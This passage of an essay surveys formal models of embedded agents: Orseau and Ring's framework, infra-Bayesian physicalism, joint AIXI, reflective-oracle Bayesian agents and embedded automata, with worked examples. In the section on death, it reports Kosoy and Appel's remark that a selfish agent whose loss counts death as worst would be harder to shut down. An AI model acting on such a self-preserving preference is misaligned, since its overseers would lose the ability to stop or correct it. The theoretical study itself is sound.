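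Suppose that only two programs are short enough, that only steps 2 and 3 count, with $\gamma_2 = \gamma_3 = 0.5$, and that a destroyed heart never recovers. The first program, Dodger, tries to move out of the way of gliders. Its heart survives to step 2 with probability 0.9, and from there to step 3 with probability 0.5. The second program, Builder, first puts up a barrier. This leaves it more exposed at first, so its heart survives to step 2 with probability 0.8, but from there it survives to step 3 with probability 1.

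The calculation starts from the end. If Dodger is intact at step 2, the value still to come is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. For Builder it is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Adding the utility of step 2 itself gives

$$V(\text{Dodger}) = 0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.675 \qquad V(\text{Builder}) = 0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8$$

Builder is the better program, although it is twice as likely to lose its heart at the first step.

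### Acting on the world and changing oneself

The calculation doesn't depend on where the barrier is. It could be a row of blocks outside Builder's original square or an extra layer of cells inside it. If both protect the heart equally well, Builder has the same value in either case.

The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. In the first stage, an action is a proposed program, an observation is the program the agent receives, and both go into the same memory. In the second stage, Orseau and Ring merge the two into a single step, leaving only the sequence of agents.

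Whether Builder has changed the world or itself therefore depends on which cells count as $\pi_t$. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur once they start interacting, and that one can treat later values of $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever the utility depends on. If the window covers the original square, the row of blocks is a change to the surroundings and the extra layer is a change to the agent. If the utility counts the black cells on the whole grid, the window covers everything and both are changes to the agent.

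They also hold that only the process that selects the initial program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice. Once the program is selected, the environment computes the agent's choices. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so the same reasoning seems to apply to them.

Orseau and Ring remark that an embedded agent must affect its environment whenever it computes. Their "environment" includes the agent, so a computation that changes only the agent's own bits is enough, and the remark does not amount to a persistence requirement. On their account, an agent can have no outside effect and still be optimal. Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block and the rest of the grid is empty. The block never changes, so it has the highest possible utility at every step, and the cells around it stay as empty as they would have been without it. The formula only ranks initial programs,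 so it does not exclude the block even if someone denies that a block is an agent. Orseau and Ring list "What is an agent?" among the questions that their framework lets people discuss.

The framework is also hard to apply, because the value of a program depends on $\rho$, which nobody knows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework includes no method for calculating $\rho$, since it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

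### Asking which programs the universe runs

An agent can't look up $\rho$. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares describes the problem from the agent's side, where the agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, offer a theory of how an agent could do this.

The laws of physics don't include any particular camera, so an agent like AIXI needs extra "bridge rules" that translate the state of the universe into the pixels it sees. These rules make every realistic hypothesis longer and therefore less probable at the start. They also give the agent's viewpoint too much importance. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels turn black. This is easy to describe in terms of pixels, so a hypothesis that physics changes afterward is only slightly longer than one that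 physics stays the same. AIXI would therefore be quite unsure what happens under the towel.

Kosoy and Appel's agent knows its own source code and locates itself by working out where the universe runs that code. Each of its hypotheses, $\Theta$, is a joint belief about $y$, a complete list of what every program outputs, and $x$, the physical state of the universe. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know the whole list, just as most people don't know the hundredth digit of pi. Its beliefs about physics may be connected with its beliefs about the list.

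This belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss (a number it tries to keep low) across the set. The set represents uncertainty to which the agent can't assign definite probabilities. Kosoy explains in the discussion that the theory needs this kind of uncertainty because, with ordinary probabilities, it would more or less imply that every program is always running. If you already know what 2 + 2 is, you can't find out whether the universe is calculating it by checking whether the answer shows up.

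The central step is the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis and works out which programs the universe runs under it. To each possible pair of $y$ and $x$, it adds a set $\alpha$ that contains $y$ and any other lists of outputs that the physical state doesn't distinguish from $y$. Roughly, replacing $y$ with any other list in $\alpha$ must still give a possibility that $\Theta$ allows. If all the lists in $\alpha$ agree on what a program outputs, the physical state reflects that output, and the program counts as running.

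### A program and a lamp

Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and its hypothesis concerns a lamp. If the output is 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.9. If the output is 0, it is on with probability 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the program not running is

$$1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\phi(0), \phi(1))$$

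where $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the two probability distributions for the lamp. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, here 0.7. The universe therefore runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, the distance would be zero and the hypothesis would give no reason to think that the program was running.

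Under this theory, a program runs only where its output makes a physical difference. This is close to the capacity reading of the persistence requirement, because it compares what would happen with different outputs. But the difference can be anywhere in the physical state, including the hardware that runs the program. The woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head meets the condition if the resulting state of her brain depends on the answer. The difference doesn't have to last either, since a physical state can be a complete history, as it is when Kosoy and Appel apply their theory to ordinary agents. So the theory allows an agent without lasting outside effects, but it can't locate an agent whose outputs make no difference to anything, even inside its own hardware.

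### Real memories and death

The agent's source code $G$ takes a history of past actions and observations, $h$, and returns the next action. Someone could run $G$ on a history that never happened, and the agent can't tell from $h$ whether its memories are real. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat $h$ as a real memory only if the universe ran $G$ on the history before each action in $h$ and $G$ returned that action. When the agent evaluates a policy, it supposes that $G$ follows the policy only after real memories. They call this definition tentative.

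For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, they propose the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}} = \min_{h}\ \max_{d}\ L(d)$$

The minimum is over the histories that the agent really experiences, and the maximum is over all the complete lives $d$ that could continue each history. $L(d)$ is the loss of a complete life. Suppose a complete life lasts ten days and its loss is the number of painful days. If the universe runs the agent for all ten days and three are painful, the loss is 3. If it stops running the agent after four days, one of which was painful, the formula counts the six missing days as painful and the loss is 7. If the universe runs two copies of the agent, one in each of these ways, only the copy with the lower loss counts and the loss is 3.

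In this sense, an agent dies when the computation of its further behaviour no longer has any effect on the state of the universe. Death is always the worst way for a life to continue. Kosoy and Appel note that a selfish agent of this kind would be harder to shut down.

### Why running more programs is never worse

The theory allows loss functions other than the formula for selfish agents, but all of them must satisfy the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, if the outputs of programs are held fixed, the loss can't rise when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. However much the agent dislikes green rooms, a universe in which it sees neither room must be at least as bad as one in which it sees only one, and a universe in which it sees both must be at least as good as any other.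 In general, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse.

The principle follows from a limit on what the bridge transform can show. A hypothesis can establish that a program is running, but it can't rule a program out, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal it running in some tiny detail. An agent that judges its options by the worst case must therefore assume that any program it would prefer not to run is already running. This assumption lowers the value of every option equally, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent such a program from running.

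This is a serious problem for a theory of agents in general, because people can easily imagine worlds that they think are worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make them so.
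2. The formalism is wrong. However, one easy way of removing the principle also removes the guarantee that a more detailed description of the world narrows down which programs are running.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to some other outcome may be giving weight to an afterlife.
4. The principle is right, and people should accept its odd consequences.

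It is hard to believe that the third response applies to everyone who would choose death over endless torture. In a review a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. According to a note added to the essay, there do seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

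There may also be no objective answer to which programs the universe runs. If a hypothesis already states what a program outputs, the bridge transform counts that fact as present in the physical world, even if it is only something the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that a fact an agent has learned is part of the physical world, because the agent's memory is part of it. This helps with facts that somebody has learned, but two agents with different knowledge could still disagree about the rest.

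When there really is a sharp boundary between agent and environment, the theory correctly assigns each policy the same loss as the standard theory, provided that nothing simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. It doesn't yet include proofs that such an agent would learn efficiently, and the essay covers only finite sets of states and programs.

### Actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change to AIXI. The programs in AIXI's sum take the agent's actions as input and output only its perceptions. In their variant, joint AIXI, each program outputs the whole record, actions included. If $\xi(z)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $z$, then joint AIXI's probability for the next perception $e_t$, after history $h$ and action $a_t$, is

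$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

It then chooses actions to maximize its expected reward, as AIXI does, but it also treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Each time it acts, the programs that predicted the action gain weight relative to the others, so their predictions about everything else count for more.

Wyeth and Hutter test this in a very simple environment, which returns each action to the agent as its next perception. They show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next perception will match its action. Infinitely often, it gives the correct perception a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the probability it assigned to the whole record would be below 0.00003 after a hundred such steps, and would keep falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids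 this problem because one of its programs is the copying environment itself, which is always right. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct perceptions therefore never falls below a fixed positive level.

The failure may never occur in practice. No computer program could generate the sequences that cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them. They make this assumption because joint AIXI's own actions are incomputable and so fall outside its hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything about those actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

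They also find a partial repair. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output, as if the interaction had ended. Rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1 makes joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance is an open problem. The rescaling is awkward for an account of embedded agents, because it leaves no probability for the interaction ending, so the agent treats its own continuation as certain.

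Joint AIXI can exist without lasting outside effects. In the copying environment, an action does not have to affect anything beyond the next perception, and joint AIXI is equally well defined in a passive environment, where its actions affect nothing. But it is embedded in the limited sense that it treats its actions as products of the same laws as its perceptions, although no computable universe could run it.

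### Predicting a universe that includes oneself

Meulemans and colleagues want agents that can make consistent predictions about each other. When two agents predict each other, a good prediction by either one has to include its own future behaviour. The researchers define an embedded Bayesian agent as one that has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything around it will behave. The agent updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it perceives, and uses the updated beliefs to plan.

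Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its beliefs give some weight to the universe it is actually in. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent. Joint AIXI doesn't meet it. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that widens the set of hypotheses to include universes containing agents of the same kind, as well as all computable universes.

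Their main result about behaviour is that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, including about how its behaviour correlates with that of others.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why the correlation matters. Two copies of one program each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, defecting pays more, so an agent that treats its choice as independent of its twin's will defect. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about the twin. If it believes that the twin will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects

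$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

Cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For an exact copy $q$ is 1, so both agents cooperate and each gets 3 points.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent considers simpler universes more likely, its beliefs imply some mutual information between its policy and its environment before it sees any evidence. A universe with two copies of a program is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated programs, because the description needs to include the program only once.

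This is another case where an action has mutual information with something it doesn't affect. If someone reached into one of the computers and forced that copy to defect, the other copy would still cooperate. The embedded agent compares the world in which both copies cooperate with the world in which both defect, but its action causes only the difference in its own move. The usual test for an effect changes the action and keeps everything that doesn't depend on it the same, so such an agent can have good reasons for a choice beyond its effects.

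This account does not require effects to last. The points in the dilemma could vanish as soon as the game ends. Even in a universe where its perceptions never depend on its actions, an embedded Bayesian agent would form beliefs and choose the policy that seemed best.

### An automaton inside a larger computer

Reflective oracles give agents unlimited computing power, which no part of a real universe has. Lewandowski and colleagues instead assume that the agent is a finite machine inside a world that can carry out any computation. Their agent, mentioned earlier, is an embedded automaton whose input, output and memory cells all belong to a world such as the Game of Life.

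They show when this arrangement reproduces the standard loop. Suppose one step of the automaton takes $k$ steps of the world. If the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can influence the memory during those $k$ steps, then the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent that sees only part of its environment's state. This condition resembles the Markov blanket condition on direct influence, and it can require many input cells. In Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a memory of 10 by 10 cells needs a border of 44 input cells if $k$ is 1, and 300 if $k$ is 5. Under this condition, damage to the memory is formally an observation followed by a memory update, since a glider, for example, can't reach the memory without crossing the input cells.

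An automaton's memory size limits what it can do. With ten black-or-white memory cells, it has 1,024 possible memory states, so if its input never changes, it must begin to repeat itself within 1,024 steps. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that no embedded automaton, however large its memory, can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

They propose that such an agent should seek "interactivity". Let $\mathbb{K}(z)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $z$, and $\mathbb{K}(z \mid w)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $w$. The agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

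$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{future}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where "past" is the record of its inputs and outputs so far and "future" is the record for those $T$ steps. An agent that always outputs 0 and sees nothing new has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple. Nor does one whose inputs and outputs are coin tosses, because the past is no help in predicting them. Interactivity is high when the future is complex but the past makes it predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues show that the most an automaton can achieve lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from a constant.

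They suggest that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting, but they call this a speculative thesis. A music box that endlessly repeats one random tune of a thousand bits is a simple counterexample. It never adapts to anything, yet it has nearly a thousand bits of interactivity over each repetition, because the tune is complex and anyone who has heard it once can predict the rest.

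Lewandowski and colleagues experiment with an agent that has no external environment. Its only input is its own previous action, a list of a thousand numbers. A simple linear predictor forecasts the agent's future actions, and the agent does better when the predictor would forecast well if it kept learning but badly if it stopped learning. Agents based on deep linear networks learned to produce slowly changing waves and maintained their interactivity. Adding layers helped a lot, and widening them helped a little. Agents based on a standard nonlinear network produced no predictable pattern, though Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability in the training method may be part of the reason.

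The model contains nothing outside this agent, so the agent has no lasting outside effects and therefore can't meet the persistence requirement on the actual-effect reading or the capacity reading. It meets the requirement on the return-effect reading over one step, because each action becomes its next input.
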